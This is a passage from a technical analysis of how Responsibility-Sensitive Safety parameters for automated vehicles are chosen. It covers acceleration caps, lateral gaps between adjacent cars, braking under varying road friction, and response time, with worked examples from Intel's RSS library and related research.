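Intel calculated how much the assumed acceleration adds to the safe gap between two cars at 50 km/h, with a response time of 2 seconds and the usual braking values. The gap is 40 m without acceleration, and Intel found that it doubles to about 80 m with an acceleration of about 4 m/s². The formula gives 84 m for exactly 4 m/s² and reaches 80 m at about 3.7 m/s².

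Most of the extra distance comes from braking after the acceleration has ended. In 2 seconds at 4 m/s², the car goes from 50 to 79 km/h and covers 8 m more than it would at a steady speed. Braking from 79 km/h then takes 60 m, compared with 24 m from 50 km/h.

This example uses the human response time for both cars. The starting values set the ego vehicle's response time at only 1 second. With that response time, an acceleration of 4 m/s² raises its gap from 26 to 44 m, which is still a large increase but less than double.

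Intel's acceleration value of 3.5 m/s² is near the bottom of the range it gives for standard cars, and Intel notes that sports cars can exceed the top. At 7 m/s², the ego vehicle's gap at 50 km/h would be 60 m instead of 41 m. Intel thinks regulators are more likely to limit acceleration than braking, which makes a low value easier to defend, but until they do, some cars can accelerate faster than 3.5 m/s².

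At higher speeds the same figure can be too pessimistic. A 1,500 kg car needs about 130 kW to accelerate at 3.5 m/s² at 90 km/h, even without air resistance, and many ordinary cars have less power. Intel acknowledges that acceleration depends on speed and vehicle type, but it uses a constant because the library cannot reliably identify every car and look up its acceleration. This is a good reason to use a constant for other vehicles, but a manufacturer knows how quickly its own car can accelerate.

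### Stopping the acceleration at the speed limit

A car at 50 km/h in a 50 km/h zone should not accelerate to 79 km/h, so Intel's first remedy is to assume that a car accelerates only until it reaches the speed limit. A car already at the limit is then assumed not to accelerate, which reduces the city gap from 41 to 26 m, almost exactly the gap under the German rule.

The library now includes this option as a maximum speed for the response time, described in Intel's *ad::rss::world::RssDynamics Struct Reference*. The car accelerates until it reaches that speed and then holds it, and a car that is already faster does not accelerate. The default is 100 m/s (360 km/h), which in practice means no cap. Intel's *ad::rss::map::RssSceneCreation Class Reference* describes how the library can set the cap to the speed limit on a digital map, or to 5 or 10 percent above it.

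The extra percentage makes a large difference. The table gives the safe gap for two cars travelling at the speed limit, with Intel's other values unchanged:

| Highest speed assumed in the response time | 50 km/h zone | 90 km/h zone |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 41 m | 89 m |
| Speed limit plus 10 percent | 32 m | 82 m |
| Speed limit plus 5 percent | 29 m | 73 m |
| Exact speed limit | 26 m | 64 m |
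| German half-the-speedometer rule | 25 m | 45 m |

At 90 km/h, a cap set 10 percent above the limit still allows most of the assumed acceleration. The car can gain only 3.5 m/s in one second, and the extra 10 percent allows 2.5 m/s of that. Even a cap at the exact limit leaves the gap 19 m longer than the German rule gives, mostly because of the difference between the two braking rates, which the cap does not affect.

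The cap can also make the safe gap longer for cars driving below the speed limit than for cars driving at it. If both cars are travelling at 40 km/h in a 50 km/h zone, the safe gap with an exact cap is 29 m, 3 m longer than at 50 km/h. The formula assumes the rear car may speed up to 50 km/h before it brakes, so its braking distance is the same as at 50 km/h, but the front car stops in a shorter distance because it was going more slowly. Two cars that are 26 m apart at 50 km/h can therefore enter a dangerous situation just by slowing down together to 40 km/h.

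The cap is sound for the ego vehicle as long as its software obeys the limit. The assumption is weaker for human drivers. The library treats a driver doing 60 km/h in a 50 km/h zone as one who will not go any faster, even though that driver has already shown little regard for the limit. In ordinary following the error does no harm, because the formula includes only the rear car's acceleration and the ego vehicle is the rear car. It matters more when a speeding driver is approaching a junction or coming the other way.

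### Using the car's own intention

Intel's second idea is to leave acceleration out of the formula when the ego vehicle is following another car and does not intend to accelerate. This would give the same 26 m at 50 km/h and 64 m at 90 km/h as the exact cap. It would also shorten the gap below the speed limit, from 29 m to about 19 m at 40 km/h.

Intel rejects the idea for two reasons. RSS would need data on every acceleration, including unintended ones such as rolling down a slope. And if regulators adopt the formulas as rules, a car must keep the distance regardless of its planned motion.

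The slope objection supports a much smaller allowance than 3.5 m/s². A 10 percent slope, which is steep for a road, adds only about 1 m/s². Assuming that much acceleration gives gaps of 30 m at 50 km/h and 71 m at 90 km/h, still well below the starting values. (The slope would also make braking harder, which these figures ignore.)

A stronger objection is that RSS serves as a separate check on the driving policy, the software that chooses what the car does next. Intel explains elsewhere in its documentation that RSS ignores the policy's output and assumes the worst case. If RSS relied on the policy not to accelerate, a fault in the policy could also shorten the gap that is supposed to protect against such faults.

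That objection does not apply to a limit that separate software or hardware enforces, because the car cannot exceed it, whatever the policy outputs.

Intel still prefers one set of acceleration values for all cars, because other road users do not know what the ego vehicle intends and would find it inside their safe space. This is a weak safety argument for car-following, since the car ahead does not have to respond to the gap behind it. It is a stronger argument about regulation, because a police officer can measure the distance between two cars but cannot see what limit the rear car's software enforces. A regulator could avoid this problem by approving the enforced limit before the car goes on sale.

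### Whether the defaults have changed

The suggested values have not changed in the library's recent versions. Version 5.0.0 of the library's companion map package was released in July 2025, according to PyPI (2025), the public index of Python software, and Intel's documentation still listed the same values after that release. Intel's *Releases* mention no new values between versions 4.2.0 and 4.5.3, although version 4.4.1 corrected how the speed cap works.

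These values are recommendations, because the library requires the user to enter a response time. They become defaults in software that uses the library. CARLA's *RssCheck.cpp*, which Intel wrote for the simulator, sets all the values in the table of starting values and caps acceleration at the speed limit plus 10 percent. A CARLA user who changes nothing therefore gets a gap of 32 m when following at 50 km/h in a 50 km/h zone.

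CARLA also makes an exception for stationary vehicles by assuming that they will not accelerate. Without this exception, the library would assume that a stationary car could accelerate throughout the 2-second response time, moving 7 m and reaching 25 km/h, and then need another 6 m to stop. It would treat any car waiting within 13 m of a junction as unable to stop before it, and the ego vehicle would have to react to cars that were only waiting their turn. According to a comment in the code, the exception makes up for junction checks that the library does not yet have. It makes the simulated car more useful, but less protected against waiting cars that set off at the wrong moment.

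LunaticAI's *Source code for classes.sensors.rss_sensor*, which adapts a CARLA example, keeps Intel's braking values but sets the ego vehicle's maximum acceleration to 5 m/s² and its response time to 0.5 seconds. Without a speed cap, these settings give a safe gap of 29 m at 50 km/h, compared with 41 m for Intel's.

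## Lateral values for two cars in adjacent lanes

When one car overtakes another, the two are briefly level, with no longitudinal gap between them. Whether RSS allows the manoeuvre then depends only on the lateral gap. Intel's starting values for this gap include a maximum lateral acceleration of 0.2 m/s², a minimum lateral braking of 0.8 m/s² and a lateral margin of 10 cm. Lateral braking means losing sideways speed, which a driver does by steering straight again rather than with the brake pedal. The lateral acceleration and braking values are both far lower than the library's longitudinal ones, mainly because a lane leaves so little room beside a car.

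### The lateral safe distance

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues again assume a worst case, in which each car accelerates sideways towards the other at the maximum rate for its whole response time, then brakes sideways at the minimum rate until it has no lateral speed. The distance is safe if the cars end up at least the lateral margin apart.

A car already moving towards the other at a sideways speed u covers uρ + ½ a_lat,accel ρ² during the response time ρ, and its sideways speed rises to u + ρ a_lat,accel. It then covers a further (u + ρ a_lat,accel)² / (2 a_lat,brake) while braking. The safe distance is the sum of both cars' sideways movements plus the margin.

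The 2017 paper writes this with speeds to the right as positive and car 1 on the left:

d = margin + [ ½(v₁ + v₁,ρ)ρ + v₁,ρ² / (2 a_lat,brake) − ( ½(v₂ + v₂,ρ)ρ − v₂,ρ² / (2 a_lat,brake) ) ]

Here v₁,ρ = v₁ + ρ a_lat,accel and v₂,ρ = v₂ − ρ a_lat,accel are the sideways velocities at the end of the response time. Car 2 moves left, so its velocities are negative and subtracting its movement increases the safe distance. If the bracket is negative, it counts as zero and only the margin remains.

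The formula works as intended if both cars are still moving toward each other when braking starts. If a car is moving away, the squared term adds distance when it should subtract some, so software that uses the formula must track the direction of each car's motion.

In car-following, the front car's stopping distance reduces the gap that the rear car needs, but lateral values must account for both cars' sideways movements using up the gap between them. The lateral formula also uses both cars' response times instead of one, so the 2-second response time that Intel assumes for human drivers directly affects the gap the ego vehicle needs.

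Lateral speed is measured relative to the lane, so a car that follows a bend has none, even though its passengers feel a sideways push.

### Half a metre on each side

Intel chose its values by considering two cars, each 2 m wide, driving along the centres of neighbouring lanes 3 m wide. This leaves 0.5 m between each car's side and the lane line. If neither car can cross the line during its response time and the braking that follows, they can pass each other safely.

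With a response time of 2 seconds, a car that accelerates sideways at 0.2 m/s² moves 0.4 m and reaches 0.4 m/s. It moves another 0.1 m while braking at 0.8 m/s². The total is 0.5 m, which is exactly the space available.

That calculation leaves out the margin. Two cars with 2-second response times need 0.5 m each plus the 10 cm margin, or 1.1 m, but the gap between them is 1.0 m. By the full formula, two human drivers in the centres of their lanes are therefore closer than the safe distance. The library avoids this result because one car is always the ego vehicle, whose response time is 1 second. The ego vehicle needs 0.125 m, which reduces the total to about 0.73 m and leaves 27 cm to spare.

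A lorry 2.5 m wide next to a car 2 m wide leaves a gap of 0.75 m, so a drift of 3 cm is enough to make the lateral distance unsafe. The 2017 definitions use the distance between whichever points on the vehicles give the worst case, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues mention a car with an open door as an example.

### Why the two rates differ

A car that starts with no lateral speed needs ½ a_lat,accel ρ² (1 + a_lat,accel / a_lat,brake) of lateral space. If the two rates are equal, this simplifies to a_lat,accel ρ². With a response time of 2 seconds and 0.5 m of space, the rate can be at most 0.125 m/s². Intel gives the limit as 0.1 m/s², which happens to leave room for the 10 cm margin.

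Intel rejects equal rates because a lane change at 0.1 m/s² would take almost 8 seconds. That figure matches a car that accelerates sideways for the full 3 m without braking, which takes 7.7 seconds. Such a car would still be moving sideways at 0.8 m/s when it reached the centre of the new lane. If it also had to brake at 0.1 m/s², the lane change would take about 11 seconds, compared with about 6 seconds using Intel's chosen values.

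Slow lane changes also reduce the road's capacity, because a car occupies two lanes while it moves from one to the other (*In-depth Analysis of Durations of Discretionary Lane Changes on Freeway*, 2021).

Stronger braking helps only up to a point. Even if a car could stop its sideways movement instantly, an acceleration above 0.25 m/s² would take it over the lane line within the 2-second response time. Shorter response times help much more, because the distance grows with their square. The table shows the highest lateral acceleration that lets two centred cars pass, with 2 m cars, Intel's lateral braking and the 10 cm margin:

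| Response times of the two cars | 3 m lanes | 3.5 m lanes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 s and 1 s | 0.27 m/s² | 0.38 m/s² |
| 1 s and 1 s | 0.54 m/s² | 0.73 m/s² |
| 0.5 s and 0.5 s | 1.34 m/s² | 1.75 m/s² |

The first entry is higher than Intel's 0.2 m/s² because its calculation assumes the other car can use space the ego vehicle does not need, while Intel's keeps each car to its own half of the space.

All these limits are based on the width of the lane and the wish to let cars pass each other. Intel acknowledges that cars can accelerate sideways much harder than this. A value of 0.2 m/s² is roughly the highest that can be used in the model if ordinary overtaking is to count as safe.

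### How people actually change lanes

Measured lane changes are faster than Intel's values would produce. *Estimating Acceleration and Lane-Changing Dynamics Based on NGSIM Trajectory Data* (2008) estimated from recordings of American motorway traffic that lane changes take 5 to 6 seconds, but said that methods for finding when they start and end can be somewhat arbitrary. *Developing Robot Driver Etiquette Based on Naturalistic Human Driving Behavior* (2018) found a mean duration of 4.3 seconds on American highways and 2.0 seconds on local roads.

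The time a car takes to move sideways sets a lower limit on its peak lateral acceleration. To move 3 m in 4.3 seconds, starting and ending with no lateral speed, a car must accelerate or brake sideways at 0.65 m/s² or more at some point. For 5.5 seconds, the minimum is 0.4 m/s². These values are two to three times Intel's acceleration value, and wider lanes would raise them.

*Highway traffic data* (2019) found that critically short time gaps and times-to-collision mostly occur during lane changes. It analyzed RWTH Aachen's *highD Dataset*, which contains drone recordings of more than 110,000 vehicles at six places on German highways.

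*Safety Perspective on Assisted Lane Changes* (2025) compared manual and assisted lane changes on open roads and found that most of the assistance systems used lower peak lateral speeds and accelerations than the human drivers. Yet the lane changes that drivers requested from the systems took less time on average than the manual ones, so duration alone is a poor guide to how hard a car moves sideways. A manufacturer can program a low limit for the ego vehicle, but that limit doesn't constrain the car in the next lane.

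The average over all recorded lane changes does not prove Intel's value of 0.2 m/s² wrong, because the 2017 rules limit lateral acceleration only in a dangerous situation. A driver who changes lanes at 0.65 m/s² with nobody nearby breaks no rule. A fairer test would look at drivers with another car close beside them. *Why Studying Cut-ins?* (2024) uses the highD recordings to compare cut-ins, which it identifies by the size of the gap, with other lane changes. But this argument barely applies to cut-ins, because those drivers move over despite the car beside or behind them.

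### Values that are too large

If an engineer sets both lateral rates to 1.6 m/s², eight times Intel's acceleration value, and keeps Intel's response times, the other car could move 6.4 m sideways and the ego vehicle 1.6 m. With the margin, the safe lateral distance would be 8.1 m. If the lanes are 3 m wide, a car three lanes away is only 7 m away.

If the lateral distance is never safe, the longitudinal distance is always the last to become unsafe, so the rear car has to brake. The ego vehicle could not overtake slower cars in other lanes and would have to stay behind them as if they were directly ahead. The double condition for a dangerous situation was supposed to prevent this.

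A high acceleration value is workable if the response time is short. If both lateral rates are 1.5 m/s² and both cars respond within 0.6 seconds, they need 1.08 m between them before any margin. Two human drivers on Intel's values need almost as much, 1.0 m, even though the acceleration assumed here is 7.5 times as high. A 1.08 m gap is too large for two 2 m wide cars in 3 m lanes, but it fits in 3.5 m lanes.

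Most people would struggle to respond within 0.6 seconds, but that matters less if the values are only used to find critical events in recordings. In *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios*, Reimann, Bray and colleagues (2024) searched driving data for such events, including dangerous cut-ins. They used the RSS distance only to measure danger, without the proper responses.

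### Values that are too small

Low values let cars pass comfortably but give less warning of a real cut-in. Suppose the same two cars are level with each other in 3 m lanes, and the other car begins a lane change while the ego vehicle holds its position. The other car accelerates sideways at 0.65 m/s², the lowest acceleration that could complete the lane change in the mean time of 4.3 seconds. If nobody reacts, the cars touch after 1.75 seconds.

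| Values | Gap needed before the lane change | Lateral distance becomes unsafe after | Time left before contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel's starting values | 0.73 m | 0.16 s | 1.59 s |
| No lateral acceleration assumed | 0.10 m | 0.55 s | 1.20 s |
| Other driver's response time of 0.5 s | 0.26 m | 0.83 s | 0.92 s |
| Both changes | 0.10 m | 0.99 s | 0.76 s |

With Intel's values, the formula detects this cut-in early even though the driver accelerates at more than three times the assumed rate. The formula includes the car's current sideways speed, so the required gap grows as soon as the car starts to move. Assuming an unrealistically short response time delays detection more than assuming a low acceleration. In the last two rows, the remaining time is shorter than the ego vehicle's 1-second response time, so the cars could touch before it begins to react.

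The driver who cuts in is at fault in every row, but the ego vehicle must still avoid the collision if it safely can. Under Mobileye's guide, if a car cuts in too close, the car behind should brake moderately even though it is not at fault.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Calibration and evaluation of responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS) in automated vehicle performance*, simulated 200 recorded cut-ins from Shanghai in which the time-to-collision fell below 3 seconds, replacing the human driver with adaptive cruise control. Adding RSS to the cruise control raised the average time-to-collision by 0.94 seconds. The comparison tested RSS as a whole, so it does not separate the effects of the lateral and longitudinal values.

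Elli (2021), in *AV Safety Metrics*, counts a violation only when the longitudinal and lateral distances are both unsafe. But in her calibration at Intel, she fitted only the four longitudinal numbers, using recordings of car-following, and left other driving situations to future work.

A low lateral acceleration limit also makes it harder to avoid a crash by swerving, because the 2017 paper allows swerves only within that same limit. Moving 2 m sideways takes about 4.5 seconds at 0.2 m/s², which is too slow for most emergencies, and 1.6 seconds at 1.6 m/s². But a higher limit also increases the safe distance that *Universally Safe Swerve Manoeuvres for Autonomous Driving* (2020) requires a swerving car to keep from other vehicles. One remedy would be a separate, higher limit for emergency swerves.

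### The lateral margin

No car drives perfectly straight, so the 2017 paper uses the lateral margin to allow for small wobbles. It adds the margin to the safe distance and also uses it to decide whether a car is moving sideways. If a car returns to its starting position before it strays more than half the margin to either side, its lateral speed counts as zero. With Intel's 10 cm margin, the car may wander 5 cm each way.

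Such a rule matters because the formula is very sensitive to lateral speed. With Intel's values and two centred cars in 3 m lanes, the lateral distance becomes unsafe if the other car drifts towards the ego vehicle at just 11 cm/s. But the rule depends on where the car will be a moment later, which an analyst can look up in a recording but a car on the road has to predict.

Intel keeps the margin small because little space is available and the margin covers only fluctuations. It is hard to check whether 10 cm is enough, even with good data. RWTH Aachen puts the typical positioning error in highD at less than 10 cm, which could still exceed the 5 cm wobble the margin allows.

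*SafeCast* (2025) uses a margin of 1.0 m on highways, ten times Intel's. In Intel's example, that margin alone would fill the gap between the cars. *SafeCast* predicts the movements of other road users and uses RSS values when training its prediction model, so an oversized margin does not directly make a car brake. It also estimates the lateral limits from each vehicle's recorded movements instead of fixing them in advance. A driver who has kept to the middle of the lane may therefore get a low limit just before changing lanes.

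## Braking values when road friction varies

Intel's starting values for braking are 4 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the car ahead, whatever the weather. On ice, neither car may manage even 1 m/s². Koopman and colleagues studied how this variation affects the RSS guarantee and found a gap in the formula, even though Intel funded their work and employed one of them. They also argued that few people would want to use a car that kept a single worst-case distance in all conditions.

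### Why neither braking rate is fixed

The tyres' grip on the road limits how hard a car can brake. The maximum friction force is the coefficient of friction, μ, multiplied by the force pressing the tyres onto the road. On a flat, straight road, the car's mass cancels out and the maximum deceleration is μg, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 m/s². A coefficient of 0.8, a common figure for dry asphalt, allows 7.8 m/s², while a coefficient of 0.05 allows about 0.5 m/s².

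On a downhill slope at angle θ, the limit falls to g(μ cos θ − sin θ), because the car presses less firmly on the road and gravity pulls it forwards. With a coefficient of 0.8, a 10 percent slope reduces the hardest possible braking from 7.8 to 6.8 m/s². With a coefficient of 0.1, the same slope cancels the braking, so the car cannot stop and no following distance is long enough.

A car can't brake as hard in a curve because turning uses some of the tires' grip. *VLM-CASE* limits the two accelerations combined: √(a_braking² + a_turning²) ≤ μg. On a wet road with a friction coefficient of 0.4, the limit is 3.9 m/s². A car that takes a bend of 75 m radius at 54 km/h uses 3 m/s² to turn, which leaves 2.5 m/s² for braking.

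Braking also depends on the cars. Wear, overheating or cold tyres can weaken the ego vehicle's braking, while the car ahead may brake harder than expected. Koopman and colleagues note that even the strength of that driver's leg affects how hard the car brakes. Some materials have friction coefficients above 1, so a strict proof can assume a limit on friction only by also restricting which tyres people may fit.

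Two cars on the same stretch of road can have different grip. In snow, the front car may brake on a cleared wheel track while the car behind, slightly to one side, slides on ice. *Learning to cooperatively estimate road surface friction* (2023) handles patchy ice by estimating the worst friction coefficient for each vehicle in each section of road. This is the right value for the rear car, but the cautious choice for the front car is the best grip it might find. A single estimate for the road therefore cannot be cautious for both.

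### Safe gaps from dry road to ice

Koopman and colleagues calculated safe gaps for two cars at 25 m/s (90 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 seconds and a maximum acceleration of 0.3 g (2.9 m/s²). They divided each car's braking into ranges and took the worst case in each combination, which is the lowest braking for the ego vehicle and the highest for the car ahead. These are the main results:

| Braking of the car ahead | Ego vehicle: 0.05–0.1 g | 0.3–0.4 g | 0.6–1.0 g | 1 g or more |
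|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.3 g | 621.0 m | 25.7 m | 2.2 m | 1.4 m |
| 0.5–0.6 g | 674.1 m | 78.8 m | 19.3 m | 3.6 m |
| 0.7–1.0 g | 695.3 m | 100.1 m | 40.5 m | 16.7 m |
| 1 g or more | 727.2 m | 131.9 m | 72.4 m | 48.6 m |

On a good road, if the car ahead brakes at no more than 1 g, the safe distance is 40.5 m, or 1.6 seconds. If the ego vehicle may be on ice and the car ahead has no braking limit, the safe distance is 727 m, or 29 seconds.

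The bottom row sets no upper limit on the front car's braking, so its worst case is a front car that stops instantly. An ego vehicle that brakes at 0.6 g covers 12.9 m during the response time, reaches 26.5 m/s and needs another 59.5 m to stop, for a total of 72.4 m. This total equals the gap in the table because the front car has no stopping distance to subtract. A front car that brakes at 1 g needs 31.9 m to stop, and subtracting that gives the 40.5 m in the row above.

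Removing the limit therefore adds 32 m, much more than real cars seem to require. With a limit of 12 m/s², the highest rate Intel gives for modern cars, the gap would be about 46 m.

The long distances in the ice column come mainly from the difference in grip between the two cars. If both braked at exactly 0.05 g, the formula would give 90 m. The distance in the top row is 621 m because the front car may have six times as much grip as the ego vehicle.

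That column also assumes that the ego vehicle accelerates at 0.3 g during its response time, which is not possible on a road with only 0.05 g of grip. Limiting the acceleration to 0.05 g reduces the longest gap from 727 to 662 m. The 727 m gap makes sense only if the ego vehicle accelerates on a good surface and then brakes on ice.

Driving more slowly is more practical than leaving 727 m between cars in ordinary traffic. If both cars travel at 20 km/h instead of 90, the same assumptions give a gap of 53 m.

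### Collisions while both cars are braking

The modelling for this table helped Koopman and colleagues discover that the original formula can miss collisions when the rear car has the better brakes.

Suppose both cars travel at 25 m/s (90 km/h) and the rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond, without accelerating. The rear car then brakes at 9 m/s², while the front car brakes at 4 m/s². The rear car needs 47.2 m to stop and the front car needs 78.1 m. The rear car's distance minus the front car's is negative, so the original formula gives a safe gap of 0 m.

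During the half-second response time, however, the front car slows to 23 m/s and the gap shrinks by 0.5 m. When the rear car starts to brake, it is still 2 m/s faster. The braking rates differ by 5 m/s², so the rear car takes 0.4 seconds to lose this extra speed, and the gap shrinks by another 0.4 m. Both cars are then travelling at 21.4 m/s, and the gap starts to grow. The rear car needed a starting gap of 0.9 m to avoid a collision.

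The correction calculates the gap at this closest point. It first finds how much faster the rear car is when the response time ends:

u = (v_r − v_f) + (a_max,accel + a_max,brake)ρ

The distance lost by the time the speeds match is then:

(v_r − v_f)ρ + ½(a_max,accel + a_max,brake)ρ² + u² / [2(a_min,brake − a_max,brake)]

If u is positive and a_min,brake is greater than a_max,brake, the safe gap is the larger of this distance and the original formula's result. Otherwise the original formula applies. The new expression assumes that both cars are still moving when their speeds match, and at very low speeds it can give a larger gap than necessary. If both cars in the example start at 2 m/s, it gives 0.9 m, although 0.72 m would be enough.

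The correction increases eight of the 42 distances in the full table, each by at most about 5 m. It matters most when the original formula gives zero, for example when the car ahead is on ice and the ego vehicle is not. *ScenePilot* (2026), a method for generating dangerous traffic scenarios, includes the same condition, that the gap must never become negative while both cars brake.

### Dividing the operational design domain

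An automated vehicle's operational design domain is the set of conditions, such as roads, speeds and weather, in which its makers intend it to drive. If one set of values has to cover the whole domain, the car must keep the gap needed on the worst icy hill even on a dry summer road. Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the domain into many small regions, which they call micro-ODDs, each with its own limits on quantities such as braking and slope. Engineers then use RSS to prove that the car is safe within those limits.

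Each cell in the table covers a region of driving conditions. Software estimates the current conditions and switches the car between cells. Some regions can be very narrow because their conditions are common enough to justify the effort, such as 54 to 56 mph on a fairly flat, dry divided highway. Others can be broad and use cautious values. If conditions fall outside every region, the car enters a defensive mode and would usually stop.

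Engineers can test each region physically by reproducing its calculated worst case. They can also start with a car that drives below 20 km/h in many conditions, then add higher-speed regions as they test them.

The choice of region depends on probability. When the temperature is near freezing, the car should treat ice on a bridge as likely, even before any sensor detects it. Koopman and colleagues apply the same reasoning to children near parked cars. Late at night, a child is unlikely to run out, but a ball rolling into the street sharply raises the probability, and the car should slow to a crawl. They leave the mathematics of switching between regions to future work.

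They chose this arrangement because putting probability distributions directly into the RSS equations would sacrifice much of the value of a proof. They want to permit short gaps in good conditions without claiming that conditions are always good. They call this freedom to act "permissiveness".

### Who decides which region applies?

Koopman and colleagues anticipate the objection that they are only "shuffling uncertainty around". They reply that their method puts the uncertainty into a more useful form, because it separates what engineers can prove within a region from the question of whether the car is in it.

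The separation described in the reply is correct, but a proof gives no protection when it covers the wrong region. Suppose the software selects the 40.5 m gap for a good road while the ego vehicle is on ice and can brake at only 0.05 g. The car ahead reaches a clear patch and brakes to a stop at 1 g. Even if the ego vehicle does not accelerate, it hits the stationary car at about 86 km/h.

Suppose the software estimates a one-in-a-thousand chance of ice. RSS gives one gap for the dry region and another for the icy one, but it has no rule for choosing between them at that probability. Someone has to decide how likely ice must be before the car switches to the longer gap.

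Designers must also choose the boundaries of the regions. In the 0.6–1.0 g column, the formula uses 0.6 g even if the car can brake harder. A separate region starting at 0.8 g would reduce the gap from 40.5 m to about 26 m. Koopman and colleagues accept such a split only if it shortens the gap substantially in a common situation and the car can reliably detect which side of the boundary it is on.

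Narrow regions carry another risk, because each may be so rare that it looks harmless by itself. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (Groß, Adler and colleagues, 2022) cites a clause in ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles. Under this clause, engineers must not list driving situations in such fine detail that the required level of safety falls inappropriately.

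Switching between regions can be dangerous even when the values chosen for each region are correct. If the ego vehicle's braking range drops from 0.6–1.0 g to 0.3–0.4 g behind a car that can brake at 1 g, the safe gap rises from 40.5 to 100.1 m. An ego vehicle following at the old minimum gap is then 60 m too close, though it has done nothing wrong. The 2017 proof keeps the same values for the whole drive, so it does not cover this change.

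In *Safety Implications of Runtime Adaptation to Changing Operating Conditions*, Salvi, Weiß and colleagues (2022) found in driving simulations that such hard switches can lead to critical situations. They propose changing the values gradually, which avoids violations during the transition, but the change has to begin early. To gain 60 m in 20 seconds, a car must average 3 m/s less than the car ahead, so from 25 m/s it would have to start more than 400 m before the slippery section. If the road is already slippery, a gradually falling value will overstate the car's braking for a while.

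The division into regions reduces the judgment needed in one respect, since nobody has to choose a single braking value for both summer and winter. Someone still has to decide where the boundaries between regions lie and what chance of selecting the wrong region is acceptable.

### How accurate does a friction estimate have to be?

Groß and colleagues, at the Fraunhofer research institute IESE and the supplier Bosch, give figures for that acceptable chance. They estimate the friction under the car ahead and use it to set that car's maximum braking. The dangerous mistake is to underestimate the friction, because the car could then stop sooner than expected. They limit the chance of this mistake to one in 100,000 when a human is supervising and one in a million otherwise.

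Suppose the friction estimate is 0.80 and its errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.02. To keep the chance of underestimating friction to one in a million, the car must assume a coefficient of about 0.895. Allowing a chance of one in 100,000 lowers this to 0.885, so accepting ten times the risk hardly changes the safe distance. If the standard deviation is 0.1, both limits require values above 1.1, the highest friction that Groß and colleagues consider possible, so using the estimate is no better than assuming 1.1.

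This is a good argument that better measurement makes the judgment less important, but it doesn't show that the judgment becomes unnecessary. The argument also depends on the simulation's assumption that errors follow a normal distribution even at one-in-a-million extremes, which engineers can rarely observe directly.

In simulated convoys at 60 to 80 km/h, the best method reduced the average safe gap from 33.4 to 29.0 m with a response time of 0.8 seconds, and from 14.7 to 10.4 m with a response time of 0.1 seconds. The gap shrinks by about 4.3 m in both cases (13 and 29 percent) because the estimate changes only the front car's stopping distance. The result also depends on an assumed mix of weather. The days in that mix add up to 465 a year, so the day counts can only serve as relative weights.

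### Setting braking from a camera image

*VLM-CASE* adjusts the rear car's braking instead. A vision-language model, an AI model that interprets images and text, classifies the road in front-camera images as dry, wet or snowy. A lookup table converts the label into a friction coefficient μ of 0.8, 0.4 or 0.2, and the car's minimum braking is set to μg or the mechanical limit of its brakes, whichever is lower. The model updates the label every 2 seconds, while the controller that steers and brakes the car runs 20 times a second.

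The researchers tested the adaptive controller in CARLA with a car ahead that braked hard to a stop. On snow, it succeeded in all 18 runs, while the same controller with fixed dry-road values succeeded in 9. On a wet road at night in heavy rain, the adaptive controller succeeded in 18 runs and the fixed-value version in 17.

These results are better evidence for adapting speed and steering than for adapting the following distance. The fixed controller usually had enough room to stop even on snow. It failed because it braked and steered harder than the surface allowed, and slid out of its lane.

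After training on images from the simulator, the model labelled the road surface correctly in 99.43% of test images, with about 6 errors in 1,056. This error rate is far above the one in 100,000 that Groß and colleagues would accept, although the two rates are not directly comparable because only some wrong labels are dangerous. Even if the model had made no errors in 1,056 independent images, a tester could conclude with 95% confidence only that its error rate was below about 0.3%.

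Even when the label is correct, the designer still has to choose a friction coefficient for it. *VLM-CASE* uses 0.2 for snow, which matches the friction set in its simulator, while Groß and colleagues use 0.41 for snow or wet leaves, based on measurements. The braking distance from 25 m/s is 159 m with the first value and 78 m with the second. *VLM-CASE* also has no category for ice, and black ice can look like a wet road. If the model labels black ice "wet", the assumed coefficient is 0.4, eight times the 0.05 in the icy column of the earlier table.

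The master's thesis *Road Friction Aware Adaptive Cruise Control using Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Crnic and Koutsoftas, 2025), written with Volvo Cars, uses a range of friction values instead of a single number. The range widens with distance because camera-based friction estimates are less reliable farther down the road. The controller assumes that the car ahead brakes as hard as the highest friction value in the range allows. If friction drops suddenly and the controller cannot meet all its limits, it may relax the safety distance, subject to a penalty. This keeps the controller working, but the safety distance is no longer guaranteed.

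### Measuring grip by braking hard

Most friction research relies on simulation or controlled tests, though *Development of an Adaptive Algorithm for the Automatic Emergency Braking System* reports trials of a prototype on dry, wet and snow-covered roads. In *Roadway Friction Screening and Measurement with Automated Vehicle Telematics and Control*, Li, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) explain that friction depends on how much a tyre slips against the road, rising to a peak and then falling as slip increases. Ordinary driving provides plenty of data but rarely gets near this peak, so sensors that passively observe it can establish only a lower bound on the available grip.

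A lower bound is useful for the ego vehicle's minimum braking, because the true limit can only be higher. The car ahead needs an upper bound, and observing it brake gently does not show how hard it can brake in an emergency. *SafeCast* has the same problem, since it infers braking limits from vehicles' past movements.

Li and colleagues propose that automated vehicles accelerate and brake hard on trips without passengers, while a controller keeps them from hitting other traffic. They tested the method in simulation and with a real vehicle. Koopman and colleagues had suggested a similar but smaller-scale test, in which cars occasionally apply their brakes to check that they still work as expected. A manufacturer can learn a good deal about its own car and the road from such tests, but not about the tyres and brakes of the car in front.

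A manufacturer can also avoid some of these estimates by choosing a low minimum braking value, in line with Hasuo's reading of it as comfortable braking. A value of 4 m/s² needs a friction coefficient of 0.41 on a flat, straight road, so it works on dry asphalt and on wet asphalt, for which Groß and colleagues use 0.64. With the other assumptions from the table and the front car's braking limited to 1 g, the gap at 90 km/h is 69 m instead of 40.5 m. With this longer gap, the car does not have to distinguish dry roads from wet ones, though it would still have to recognise ice.

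## Response time set by computers and networks

Response time looks like the easiest of the four numbers to measure, because a manufacturer can time its own computers but cannot know how hard the car ahead will brake. Better hardware can also reduce response time, which raises the question of how much a faster computer shortens the safe distance.

### The safe distance as a function of response time

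Grouping the terms of the safe-distance formula by powers of ρ gives a quadratic:

d = ½ k a_max,accel ρ² + k v_r ρ + v_r² / (2 a_min,brake) − v_f² / (2 a_max,brake)

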